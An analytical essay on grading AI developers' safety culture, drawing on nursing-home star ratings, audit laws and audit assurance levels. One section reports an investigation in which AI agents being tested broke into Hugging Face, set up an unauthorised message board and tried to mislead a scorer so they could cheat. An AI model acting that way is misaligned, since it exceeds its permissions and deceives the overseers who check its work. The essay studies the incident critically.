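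Graders of AI developers are not much like banks or rating agencies. They don't earn fees from a good grade or lose money on a wrong one, and they lack the feedback that banks and rating agencies get from defaults. A bank with thousands of borrowers can find out within a few years whether its opinions of managers predict defaults. There are only about a dozen leading AI developers, and the disasters that the grades are about are too rare to show whether the grades are accurate.

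Graders of AI developers can still let others test their judgement later by publishing the base grade, the adjustment and the reason for it. Griffin and Tang could expose the CDO adjustments only because they could separate the model's result from the agency's decision. With the same separation, researchers could eventually compare a developer's base and adjusted grades with less severe outcomes, such as broken commitments, security breaches and incidents the company failed to report. If the adjusted grades predict these outcomes no better than the base grades, the grader should reduce the adjustment limit or drop the adjustment.

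## US nursing home stars: ceilings and audit penalties

In the United States, a federal agency gives nursing homes an overall grade of one to five stars. The base grade comes from government inspections. Staffing and quality data, much of it reported by the homes, can then add or remove stars within published limits. The agency also has a published penalty for homes whose staffing data fail an audit.

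The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main US public health insurance programmes, rates about 16,000 nursing homes, according to Texas HHS's *About Nursing Home Compare*. This section takes its rules from CMS's technical guide, *Design for Care Compare Nursing Home Five-Star Quality Rating System* (2023), and notes later changes. The newest edition on CMS's *Five-Star Quality Rating System* web page dates from July 2026. The changes that CMS and the industry's trade association have described since 2023 affect the data and thresholds behind the ratings, not how CMS combines those ratings.

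### What the inspectors contribute

A team of health professionals visits each home about once a year, without warning, and spends several days checking it against federal requirements. CMS gives points to every deficiency the team records, according to how serious and widespread it is. An isolated problem that hurt nobody but could have caused more than minimal harm gets 4 points. A widespread problem that puts residents in immediate jeopardy gets 150, or 175 if it amounts to substandard care. Complaint investigations also add points, and so do repeat visits if the home hasn't fixed its problems by the first one.

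Recent results count for more. Under CMS's *Updates to Nursing Home Care Compare* (2025), the latest inspection and the past year's complaints make up 75% of the score, and older results make up 25%. A home with 40 points in the recent period and 120 in the earlier one would get:

0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 120 = 60

CMS ranks the homes in each state by score, with lower scores being better. CMS's *Nursing Home Compare Five-Star Quality Rating System* (2026) confirms this method for August 2026. The best 10% get five stars, the worst 20% get one, and the rest are split equally among two, three and four stars. Ranking within states makes sense because inspectors are stricter in some states than in others. But even if every home in a state improved, a fifth of them would still get one star.

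If a complaint investigation and a regular inspection less than about two weeks apart record the same deficiency, CMS counts it once, at the more serious level.

### Three homes, three results

CMS calculates the overall grade in three steps:

1. Start with the inspection rating.
2. Add a star if the staffing rating is five, or subtract one if it is one.
3. Add a star if the rating for quality measures is five, or subtract one if it is one.

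The result has to stay between one and five stars after each step. Staffing covers nurses' hours per resident and staff turnover. The quality measures cover how residents fare, such as how many have a serious fall or go to hospital.

Suppose three invented homes, Elm, Oak and Willow, all have five stars for staffing and for quality measures:

| Home | Inspection rating | Calculation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
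| Elm | 3 | 3 + 1 + 1 | 5 |
| Oak | 1 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, limited to 2 | 2 |
| Willow | 4, reduced to 2 because of abuse | 2 + 1 + 1 | 4 |

Elm gets five stars, the highest grade, although inspectors consider it average for its state. CMS tells the public that five stars mean "much above average quality", which is true of Elm only if its staffing and quality data are accurate.

Oak would have three stars if CMS only followed the steps. However, a home with one inspection star can rise by only one star overall, so Oak gets two. CMS explains that the other two ratings should not significantly outweigh visits by trained inspectors who may have found very serious problems. That reason is sound, but the limit does not apply once a home has two inspection stars. A home with two inspection stars and Oak's other ratings would get four stars overall, so two homes with almost identical inspection scores,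 on either side of the boundary, could end up two stars apart.

Willow's inspection rating cannot exceed two stars if inspectors found, in the latest inspection or in a complaint investigation in the past 12 months, that abuse had harmed a resident. The same ceiling applies if they repeatedly found abuse that could have caused harm, even if it didn't. CMS displays a warning icon beside the home's name and lifts the ceiling at the first monthly update after the home stops meeting the criteria.

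The abuse finding also adds points to Willow's inspection score, but this double counting does little harm because the other penalty is a ceiling. If the points alone had brought Willow down to two stars, the ceiling would not have lowered its rating further.

It is harder to defend Willow finishing two stars above Oak. CMS applies the ceiling to the inspection rating, and the other two ratings can then lift the home back up to four. If CMS applied the same ceiling to the overall grade, Willow would get:

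min(4 + 1 + 1, 2) = 2

Families who look at Willow's page still see the warning icon, and Willow's other inspection results were better than Oak's. But someone who sorts homes by stars would think Willow was a good home. A grader of AI developers who wanted a ceiling for confirmed retaliation would have to decide where in the calculation to apply it, because here that choice makes a difference of two stars.

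### Why the order matters

The order of the two adjustments can also change the result, because CMS enforces the limits of one and five stars after each step. For example, a home with five stars for inspections, five for staffing and one for quality measures ends with four. The staffing star has no effect because the home is already at five, and the quality measures then remove a star. If CMS applied the quality measures first, the home would fall to four and the staffing star would return it to five.

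| Inspections, staffing, quality | CMS's order | Quality measures first |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 5, 1, 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 1, 1, 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 5, 1 | 1 | 2 |

In these cases the last step decides the result, so the quality measures have more influence than staffing. This is an odd choice if the aim is to limit self-reported evidence, because under the 2023 rules insurance claims provide only about 41% of the maximum score for quality measures, and the homes' own assessments of their residents provide the rest. CMS could remove the effect by adding the two adjustments together before applying the limits.

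### The penalty for failing a staffing audit

Nursing homes must report their staff's hours every quarter through the Payroll-Based Journal (PBJ). CMS's *PBJ Policy Manual* (2025) traces this duty to the Affordable Care Act, and CMS's *PBJ Policy Manual FAQ* (2025) requires homes to report data that an auditor can verify, for instance from payroll. CMS audits some homes. According to State of Oklahoma's *How to Audit Your PBJ Staffing Reports*, a guide for homes, the auditors send a letter and the home uploads supporting documents by a deadline.

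These are the main penalties in the 2023 guide:

| Failure | Effect on the ratings | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| The home submits no staffing data on time | One star for staffing | The quarter |
| It doesn't respond to a staffing audit | One star for staffing | Three months |
| The audit finds significant discrepancies | One star for staffing | Three months, possibly longer if a repeat audit finds the same problem |
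| An audit finds that it recorded schizophrenia diagnoses wrongly | One star for quality measures overall | Six months, and until CMS verifies a correction |

CMS's *Transition to Payroll-Based Journal (PBJ) Data* (2018) explains that CMS will presume low staffing at a home that fails the audit or submits nothing, so an auditor doesn't have to prove that the home was short of nurses for the penalty to apply. This removes the advantage a home might gain by withholding bad records, and it is fair to expect an employer to have a payroll.

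The threshold is less clear, because the guide refers only to "significant discrepancies". In Skilled Nursing News' *CMS Peels Back Curtain on Why Providers Receive PBJ Audits* (2018), a CMS spokesperson gave three examples: a difference of more than 4% between reported and verified hours, one that would change the home's star rating, and one that would change how the home compares with its state's average. Since these were only examples, a home with a 3% error couldn't be sure of passing.

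A home that disagrees with the auditor seems to have few options. The guide describes no process for disputing audit penalties, although it does describe one for inspection findings, which CMS publishes at once but leaves out of the score until the dispute ends. *Payroll Based Journal* (2026), from the nursing home and assisted living trade association AHCA/NCAL, warns that CMS accepts no corrections to a home's data after the submission deadline. The penalties last three months, which limits the damage from a mistaken audit finding, but a right to have someone else review the finding would be better.

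CMS considers a lighter penalty if a nursing home admits errors after learning of a schizophrenia audit but before the audit starts. For example, CMS might hide the home's rating for quality measures instead of reducing it to one star. This gives homes a reason to admit errors, but a home might wait to do so until it hears that auditors are coming.

### What the penalty costs

Oklahoma's guide tells homes that a failed staffing audit lowers the overall grade by one star. This is often right, but the actual loss depends on the other ratings. For homes that had five stars for both staffing and quality measures, the algorithm gives:

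| Inspection rating | Overall before the audit | Overall after failing it | Stars lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

A home in the middle loses two stars because it loses the bonus for excellent staffing and also receives the deduction. For a home at the top, the quality measures restore the star that the audit removed. A home at the bottom can't fall below one star in the second step, and the quality measures then lift it to two, as before. Its page would still show the one-star staffing rating, but its overall grade would not change.

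If the audit penalty were subtracted last, homes with the best and worst inspections would lose a star, like the others.

The rules once had a more serious flaw, which could reward a home for unusable data after the penalty ended. The staffing rating has a maximum of 380 points, of which 130 are for low turnover. If an audit invalidated one quarter's data, CMS left turnover out for as long as that quarter was part of the calculation, which uses six quarters. It then scaled up the remaining points. Suppose a home had 215 of the 250 points for staffing levels and the minimum of 20 for turnover:

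215 + 20 = 235, three stars

215 × 380 ÷ 250 ≈ 327, five stars

The home would score higher without its turnover data and could gain an overall star. CMS announced that, from April 2024, homes with missing or erroneous data would get the lowest possible score for turnover. Under that rule, this home's score stays at 235.

### How accurate the homes' reports are

In June 2026, the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) published *CMS's Processes Were Not Effective in Ensuring the Accuracy of Staffing Information*, an audit of the hours nursing homes reported for registered nurses. The auditors sampled 100 items from the March 2024 data and checked whether records supported the hours. In 45 items, the homes had reported a net total of 748.5 unsupported hours. In two more, the homes provided no documents for 336 hours.

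From this sample, the auditors estimated that homes reported about 938,000 unsupported hours in the month, or 5% of the total, for about 53,000 nurses. That is nearly 18 hours, or roughly two shifts, per affected nurse. The national figures are considerably uncertain because the sample was only 100, but the estimated average error is larger than the 4% that CMS once gave as an example of a significant discrepancy at a single home.

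The audit shows that the data are unreliable, but not that 5% of the hours were fraudulent. LeadingAge (2026), an association of non-profit providers, attributes the errors to homes that reported hours nobody had worked, included meal breaks or training, or left out paid hours that nurses had worked. These omissions make a home look worse. The estimates also don't show how many star ratings were too high, because extra hours raise a rating only if they move a home across a threshold.

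The inspector general faulted CMS as well as the homes. The *Senior Care Policy Brief* (2026) from LTCCC, an advocacy group for residents, reports that the auditors found CMS had not ensured that homes corrected known reporting problems and had not effectively told homes which errors kept recurring. An audit penalty deters careless reporting only if homes expect to be audited.

The data on antipsychotic drugs had a different problem. These drugs can be dangerous for residents, and some homes use them as a restraint, so CMS publishes the share of long-stay residents who receive them. It excludes residents with schizophrenia, for whom the drugs may be appropriate. Suppose 20 of a home's 100 residents take antipsychotics and none has schizophrenia. If staff falsely record the diagnosis for ten of the 20, the reported rate falls from 20% to 11%:

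(20 − 10) ÷ (100 − 10) ≈ 11%

The inspector general warned in 2021 that the homes' assessments might not capture everyone who was prescribed the drugs. CMS has since added insurance claims and used them to check the diagnoses. This raises the national rate from 14.64% to 16.98%, an increase of about a sixth. CMS attributes part of the increase to prescriptions outside the seven days that a home's assessment covers, so the gap isn't a measure of dishonesty. But it shows how much a measure can improve when the grader also has data that the home doesn't control.

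AHCA/NCAL's *CMS Posts Updates to the Nursing Home Five-Star Quality Rating System* dates the change to January 2026. The first version mistakenly included some residents with a history of schizophrenia. According to AHCA/NCAL's *CMS Releases Updated Five-Star Quality Rating Program Technical User’s Guide* (2026), CMS corrected this in April and said the effect on ratings was small.

CMS has tightened two other rules that affect how far reported data can raise a grade. Since July 2022, a home has needed five stars for staffing to earn the extra star, whereas four could be enough before. If Elm had four stars for staffing, it would have received five stars overall under the old rule and would receive four now. CMS also regularly raises the thresholds for quality measures by half of the average improvement in scores, and did so again in July 2026 (AHCA/NCAL's *CMS Updates Five-Star Technical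 User’s Guide for July 2026 Refresh* (2026)). If the average score rises by 40 points, the thresholds rise by 20, whether the cause is better care or more flattering records.

### Inspections as a base, and AI developers

These findings support CMS's decision to start from inspections. A home can prepare its records before submitting them, but it doesn't know when inspectors will arrive, and they can compare its records with what they see. The home also has strong reasons to report good figures, because insurers, lenders and state regulators use the stars in decisions about payments and loans, as AHCA/NCAL's *Five-Star Quality Rating System* explains.

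Inspections have weaknesses too. They vary between states despite federal training and checks on a 5% sample. After the pandemic, CMS had a backlog of inspections and an inspection budget that had not grown since 2015, so some ratings relied on visits more than 45 months old. CMS responded by dropping the oldest of the three inspections from the score, and expected this to change the inspection ratings of about 20% of homes. Last quarter's payroll data may be more informative than an old inspection, even if they contain errors, so it is reasonable to let staffing data adjust the grade, provided that someone audits them.

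A grader of AI developers would have trouble copying the base grade. Ranking works for thousands of homes that provide similar services, but the AI Safety Index covers only nine companies, so the top 10% would be less than one company. Homes that participate in Medicare or Medicaid also have to admit inspectors, who apply the same federal requirements everywhere. Graders of AI developers have no right to enter and inspect companies and no common inspection standard, so most of their evidence is more like the homes' self-reports than the inspections.

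The limit on self-reported evidence is easier to adapt. A grader could let a company's unverified survey answers raise its grade by one step at most, and withdraw that step if the company refused to let anyone check them. CMS's harsher presumption, that a home with missing records is understaffed, would be harder to justify for a developer. Nursing homes are legally required to keep and report those records, while a developer may never have recorded how it treated engineers who objected to a release.

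## Audits of AI developers and what their findings could show

In late 2026, graders of AI developers have few independent findings to use. An Illinois law requires annual audits starting in 2028, and California has until 2029 to set up a register of AI auditors. Six companies have promised the White House that they will work with outside auditors, but they have not promised to publish the results. For now, graders must rely mostly on voluntary evaluations and investigations whose terms the developer helps to set.

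### Two laws and a voluntary accord

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must hire a third party to audit it every year. The auditor must have access to experts in the safety of such models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California's nor New York's law on frontier AI requires independent audits.

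The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". This requirement is vague for AI because standards for how companies should work with outside assessors are still at an early stage, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and security information, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why.

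The audit may not cover retaliation against staff. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Skadden, describes an audit of compliance with the Act's obligations. But the Act requires an audit of compliance with only one section, which deals with the developer's safety framework and its public statements about risk. The ban on retaliating against whistleblowers is in a different section. The audited section does require a developer to follow its own framework, so the audit would cover retaliation if the framework promised not to retaliate, and a company could narrow its audit by promising less in its framework.

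California's AB 1405, which became law in September 2026, regulates AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from 2029 without registering with the state. Auditors must avoid conflicts of interest, and the state can remove those who break the rules. The final law bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with the audited company only while they are taking part in the audit, whereas an earlier version of the bill barred them from taking one for 12 months afterwards. The state will publish information about the auditors, but the audit report goes to the company.

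The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an earlier version of the bill, *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), describes it as setting minimum standards for AI audits under state statutes. If that is still the scope, another law must require the audit and set the criteria for passing it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a companion bill, SB 813, on the same day. CIO Dive reports that SB 813 sets out how third-party organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law.

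President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026) and one page long (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). Each company promises to have an external auditor or evaluator check whether its controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. The accord names no common auditor and no single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*).

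| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who audits | A third party that the developer hires, with relevant expertise and no financial interest | Auditors registered with the state | An independent auditor or evaluator |
| Against what standard | The Act's rules and the developer's own framework | Rules for auditors' conduct; other laws would set the criteria for developers | Whether controls work as the company intended |
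| What becomes public | A summary and a redacted report | Information about the auditors | No promise to publish; reports go to a board committee |
| Start | 2028 | 2029 | No date |

A company's controls can work as intended and still be too weak. If Birch, the hypothetical developer that silences its staff, set up its reporting channel to identify troublemakers, an auditor could correctly confirm that the channel works as intended.

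### Why one clean audit is worth more than another

Suppose two auditors report no serious problems at Birch. One spent three weeks testing a model and reading documents Birch gave her. The other spent six months comparing personnel files with what employees told her in interviews. The second report is much better evidence about how Birch treats its staff, as long as Birch didn't pick the interviewees or control what the auditor wrote.

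Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make such differences visible:

| Level | Duration | Access to the organisation | What the audit can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Written statements and interviews with a few key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least months | Decision records, past incidents and interviews across departments | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; long-running concealment |
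| AAL-3, high | Several years | Any system, process or decision, and all relevant staff | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access for several independent teams, with unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Auditors also get deeper access to the models at higher levels. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only AAL-1 was achievable. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in it, and the two higher levels in 2027 at the earliest. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. Some of them work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and could gain from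 more demand for audits. The levels are still useful, because they require auditors to state what their work can't detect.

The AAL descriptions first mention an assessment of safety culture at AAL-3. An AAL-2 auditor could still learn a good deal about it by reading records of staff concerns and asking people in several departments how the company makes decisions in practice. An AAL-1 auditor takes most of what the company tells her at face value. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an evaluation that also relied partly on the company's word. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, was more confident in its results for GPT-5 because of OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist".

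Suppose a grader thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer punishes people who raise concerns. If it does, a limited audit would discover this 20% of the time and a moderate one 70% of the time, and neither ever makes a false accusation. After a clean report, the chance that the problem exists is:

limited audit: (0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7) ≈ 26%

moderate audit: (0.3 × 0.3) ÷ (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7) ≈ 11%

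The numbers are invented, but a limited audit that finds no problems should clearly change the grader's mind very little. A limited audit that finds retaliation should count for more, because even a brief search can turn up solid evidence. There is therefore a good case for letting a low-level audit lower a culture grade but not raise it.

The Illinois law doesn't specify what level of assurance an audit must provide. It gives the auditor access to all "materials" reasonably necessary for the work but doesn't mention interviews with employees, which matter more for auditing safety culture than for most other subjects.

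### Four opinions from financial audit

An assurance level describes how far readers can rely on a conclusion. Financial auditors have standard terms for the conclusion itself. They call a problem material if it could affect the decisions of someone relying on the accounts, and pervasive if it isn't confined to one part of them or undermines them as a whole. Suppose an auditor applied the same terms to Birch's treatment of employees who report concerns:

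| Opinion | Meaning in a financial audit | What it could mean at Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | The accounts are fair in all material respects | Birch protected the employees in every case |
| Qualified | The accounts are fair except for a material problem, or an area the auditor couldn't check, that isn't pervasive | Birch failed to protect them in one department |
| Adverse | The accounts contain material and pervasive errors | Managers punished people across the company |
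| Disclaimer | The auditor couldn't get enough evidence, and the gap could hide material and pervasive errors | Birch withheld the personnel files |

A grader could respond differently to each opinion, for example by lowering the grade one letter for a qualified opinion and capping it for an adverse one. A disclaimer is harder to handle because the reason for it matters. Lowering Birch's grade seems fair if it withheld the files, but the grade should stay the same if the auditor lacked a reliable method for checking something.

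An auditor could express any of the first three opinions in the report that Illinois requires, since she has to address both substantial compliance and material deviations. The law has no separate category for a disclaimer. The auditor could explain in the methodology section that she lacked evidence, but the developer publishes the summary, and many people will read only that.

Even an unqualified audit opinion means only that a company's accounts are fair, and the company can still be close to bankruptcy. Likewise, an AI developer could get a clean report in Illinois for following a weak framework.

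### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

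The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of agents' work, which included the agents' written reasoning. It also gave them about 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had set up without permission. The investigators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers as well. They couldn't query the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data. OpenAI twice invited them back to examine it.

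They conclude that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another communicated on the message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They also conclude that the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and that the agents seem to have wanted mainly to learn how an automated scorer would judge their work, so that they could cheat. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, although many tried to mislead the scorer.

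Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that most of the records lacked small parts of an agent's activity, and that agents had falsified details in at least 7% of them, apparently as tests. There was far too much material for three people to read, so much of the analysis was done by AI agents running on one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The researchers noticed no lies in its work but couldn't rule them out.

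OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, all about the models, their instructions and their behaviour. Other questions were out of scope, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how it investigated the incident. The investigation therefore couldn't establish anything about OpenAI's safety culture. For example, OpenAI has said that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. An auditor assessing culture would ask who at OpenAI knew about this before July, whether they reported it and what their managers did. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was unaware of the attack while it was happening. That might be because its monitoring was poor or because staff ignored warnings, and only the second would be evidence about culture.

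The nine researchers were "forthcoming and collaborative", which reflects well on them. But they were helping to investigate an incident that OpenAI had already acknowledged, so their cooperation doesn't show whether an engineer there could have objected to the tests beforehand.

The investigation also doesn't clearly match any of the assurance levels. The investigators had access to the agents' reasoning, which goes beyond simple testing, but the investigation lasted only six days, shorter than even a typical AAL-1 audit. They also had no standard to judge the company against, such as "the company must detect unauthorised communication between agents within 24 hours", so their conclusions aren't audit findings in the strict sense.

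OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators say they noted every redaction that was important to their conclusions. One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the version on the forum LessWrong, still criticised OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. A grader could reasonably give OpenAI some credit for openness because it quickly shared a great deal of sensitive material, but the report isn't a reason to raise or lower a grade for culture.

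The evidence about OpenAI's other outside help is weaker because it is a statement by the company, not a finding by the advisers. OpenAI (2026) said that the security firm CrowdStrike and other advisers were helping to validate its understanding of the attack.

### What an auditor could check about risk culture

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, would give an auditor a more useful starting point on culture. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign the chapter on safety and security agree to promote a healthy risk culture, and the Code gives seven examples of what may indicate one. Most of them combine facts that an auditor can verify with questions that need her opinion:

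| Sign in the Code | What an auditor could verify | What needs opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders set the tone, for example by explaining the framework to staff | What they told staff, and when | Whether they act as though they mean it |
| Staff can discuss and challenge decisions about risk | Recorded objections and the responses to them | Whether people hold back objections |
| Incentives and independence discourage excessive risk-taking | Bonus rules and reporting lines | Whether the independence is sufficient |
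| Anonymous surveys show that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels and understand the framework | The questions, response rate and results | Whether staff trusted the promise of anonymity |
| Staff use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on reports appropriately | The number of reports, dates and actions taken | Whether the actions were appropriate |
| The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year and makes it easy to find | The notices and the policy | Very little |
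| The company doesn't retaliate against workers who inform the authorities about serious risks | Dismissals, demotions and lawsuits | Whether a bad review or a hostile atmosphere was retaliation |

The annual notice about whistleblowing is the easiest sign to verify but one of the least informative, because Birch could send it and still punish anyone who used the policy. How often staff use reporting channels is more informative but ambiguous. If a company with 3,000 employees received no reports in a year, its staff might have had nothing to report, or they might have been afraid to report it. An auditor would have to compare the number with other evidence, such as whether staff had known about problems that surfaced later.

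Retaliation is probably the best basis for changing a grade, although establishing it takes some judgement. An auditor can check the recorded dates of a complaint and a dismissal, and whether the company treated others with similar performance the same way. Harder judgements, such as whether leaders are sincere, are better used in a written comment or as a reason to investigate further.

The Code offers these as examples, so a developer doesn't have to show all of them. A grader who turned them into a checklist would have to decide which were essential.

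### When refusing an audit pays

A rule that lowers grades for bad findings gives companies a reason to avoid audits. Suppose a confirmed problem costs 20 points, a clean audit earns nothing and a company without an audit keeps its grade. Alder, the hypothetical developer with a good safety culture, has a 10% chance of a bad finding, and Birch has an 80% chance. On average, accepting an audit would cost them:

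Alder: 0.1 × 20 = 2 points

Birch: 0.8 × 20 = 16 points

Refusing an audit carries no penalty, so Alder and Birch should both refuse, and the grader learns nothing about either. If the penalty were 10 points, Alder would accept and Birch would still refuse, so the grader could tell them apart. If it were 20 points, the same as for a bad finding, neither could gain by refusing. The US nursing home rating system uses this last approach. A home that ignores a staffing audit gets the same staffing rating as one that fails it.

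If audits were cheap and common, graders would not need to penalise a company for refusing one, because readers would assume the worst about it. At present, few AI developers have had their management audited, so refusing hardly makes a company stand out. A developer might also have a respectable reason to refuse, such as fear of leaks or a price of $1 million. A grader who penalises refusal should therefore accept audits with strict security rules, like the on-site reviews and limits on note-taking that Illinois permits, and expect less of small companies.

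Legal penalties can leave the same problem in place. In Illinois, a developer that skips its first audit faces a fine of up to $1 million, which is roughly the price of an AAL-2 audit and only 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the law's threshold. An audit that exposed three breaches of its framework could cost more, if the Attorney General treated each breach as a separate violation:

$1 million + $3 million + $3 million = up to $7 million

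A developer that skipped the audit could still be investigated, and it would face a fine of up to $3 million if it skipped one again. But a company that expects bad findings might prefer paying the first fine to being audited.

A grader could instead set a ceiling, such as no grade above a B without a moderate-assurance audit. A ceiling is easier to defend than a deduction because it doesn't assume the company is hiding something. But the highest overall grade in the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index was a C+, so a ceiling at B would give none of those companies a reason to accept an audit soon.

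Rewarding companies for being audited would encourage more audits, and SaferAI already gives points for committing to one. But a company might buy the narrowest audit that earned the points, so the reward should depend on the auditor's access, independence and scope. A grader could also give companies a few months to fix a faulty procedure before lowering the grade. Confirmed retaliation shouldn't get the same grace period, because rehiring a dismissed engineer doesn't quickly reassure the colleagues who saw her lose her job.

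Companies can also withhold bad findings. Where the report goes only to the company, as it does under California's law, a developer could commission three audits and publicise only the most favourable. A public list that recorded each audit before it began would let graders notice when a report was never published.

Even published reports may be too favourable, because developers choose and usually pay their auditors. Illinois bans payment that depends on the result, but a developer could still hire a more lenient firm the following year, much as sellers of complex debt could choose among rating agencies. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for lenient auditors, and a non-profit body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They would require someone other than the audited company to pay for audits at AAL-3. They also want governments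 to require audits when they buy AI systems, so that a developer that refused one would miss out on sales as well as a better grade.

After a serious incident, when the evidence matters most, a company has more to fear from outside investigators and a stronger reason to keep them out. METR wants companies to log cases of agents misbehaving and have independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the company's own investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The critic on LessWrong went further, suggesting that the law should compel companies to admit investigators once an incident reaches a predetermined severity. Such an investigation would help in grading safety culture only if it also covered what employees knew and what happened when they spoke up.

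## One developer graded under five rules

Maple is an invented AI developer with a base score of 2.6 on the Future of Life Institute's 4.3-point scale, which is a C+ if the grader rounds down. That score already includes Maple's good written policies, such as a ban on retaliation, but it leaves out two other pieces of evidence. Three former engineers say managers cut their bonuses or dismissed them after they objected to a release, and emails support two of these accounts. An independent auditor also found that Maple released a model before its testers had finished, which broke the company's own safety framework.

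### Five rules, three different grades

For the small fixed weight, suppose the grader uses SaferAI's weights, 2.5% for culture and 5% for audit, and gives Maple zero for both. (SaferAI would not count the retaliation, because it considers only frameworks.) For free panel judgement, suppose five reviewers see all the evidence and each give Maple one overall letter. For the two rules that move the grade by steps, suppose the assessors think Maple deserves to fall three steps, where a step is one place on the letter scale, such as from C+ to C.

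| Rule | Sum | Maple's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Small fixed weight | 0.925 × 2.6 + 0.025 × 0 + 0.05 × 0 = 2.405 | C+ |
| Free panel judgement | (2.7 + 2.3 + 2.0 + 1.7 + 1.0) ÷ 5 = 1.94 | C- |
| One step either way | C+ − min(3, 1) = C | C |
| One step down only | C+ − min(3, 1) = C | C |
| Ceiling of C while the finding is open | min(C+, C) = C | C |

Under the fixed weight, Maple keeps its letter grade however badly it treats its staff. The lowest possible scores for culture and audit would take less than 0.2 points off its grade, and it would have to lose more than 0.3 to drop to a C.

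The panel's result depends on who is on it. Five other reviewers who followed the same rules might give Maple two grades of B-, two of C+ and one of C, which average 2.4, a C+.

Research on economic forecasting gives some reason to distrust free judgement. *Judgment in macroeconomic output growth predictions* (2024) covers 23 years of US growth forecasts and finds that more than 70% of the forecasters would have been more precise if they had added no judgement to the baseline. Unlike graders of AI developers, these forecasters soon learned whether they had been right. But a base grade drawn mostly from company documents is probably a much weaker starting point than an economist's baseline, so judgement has more room to improve on it.

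The other three rules all give Maple a C, but the results match only because of its base grade. If that grade were an A-, the same evidence would leave Maple with a B+ under either step rule and a C under the ceiling.

The retaliation also has no effect on the grade under this ceiling. Maple's grade returns to C+ once it corrects its release procedure and the auditor closes the finding, even if it has done nothing for the engineers it dismissed. A grader who wants retaliation to affect the grade under a ceiling needs a separate condition for it.

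### The general formula

The three rules that keep the adjustment apart from the base grade are versions of one formula:

final grade = the lower of the ceiling and (base grade + limited adjustment)

*g* = min(*c*, *b* + *a*)

For the arithmetic, the letter grades run from F = 0 and D- = 1 up to A+ = 12, so a C is 5 and a C+ is 6. The last column below shows Maple's grade under a scheme that combines one step down with the ceiling of C.

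| Symbol | Meaning | Maple |
|---|---|---|
| *b* | The base grade | 6 |
| *j* | The change the assessors think the evidence deserves, in steps | −3 |
| *d* | The most steps an adjustment may take away | 1 |
| *u* | The most steps an adjustment may add | 0 |
| *a* | The limited adjustment: *j*, or the nearest limit if *j* goes beyond it | −1 |
| *c* | The ceiling, which is 12 if no condition applies | 5 |
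| *g* | The final grade, which cannot be below 0 | 5 |

"One step either way" means *u* and *d* are both 1, and "one step down only" means *u* is 0 and *d* is 1. With a ceiling alone, both are 0. Under a fixed weight, the evidence changes *b*, with no separate adjustment. A free panel produces *g* directly, so nobody can tell what *b* and *a* would have been.

The order of the steps matters when a scheme has both an adjustment and a ceiling:

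adjustment first: min(5, 6 − 1) = 5, a C

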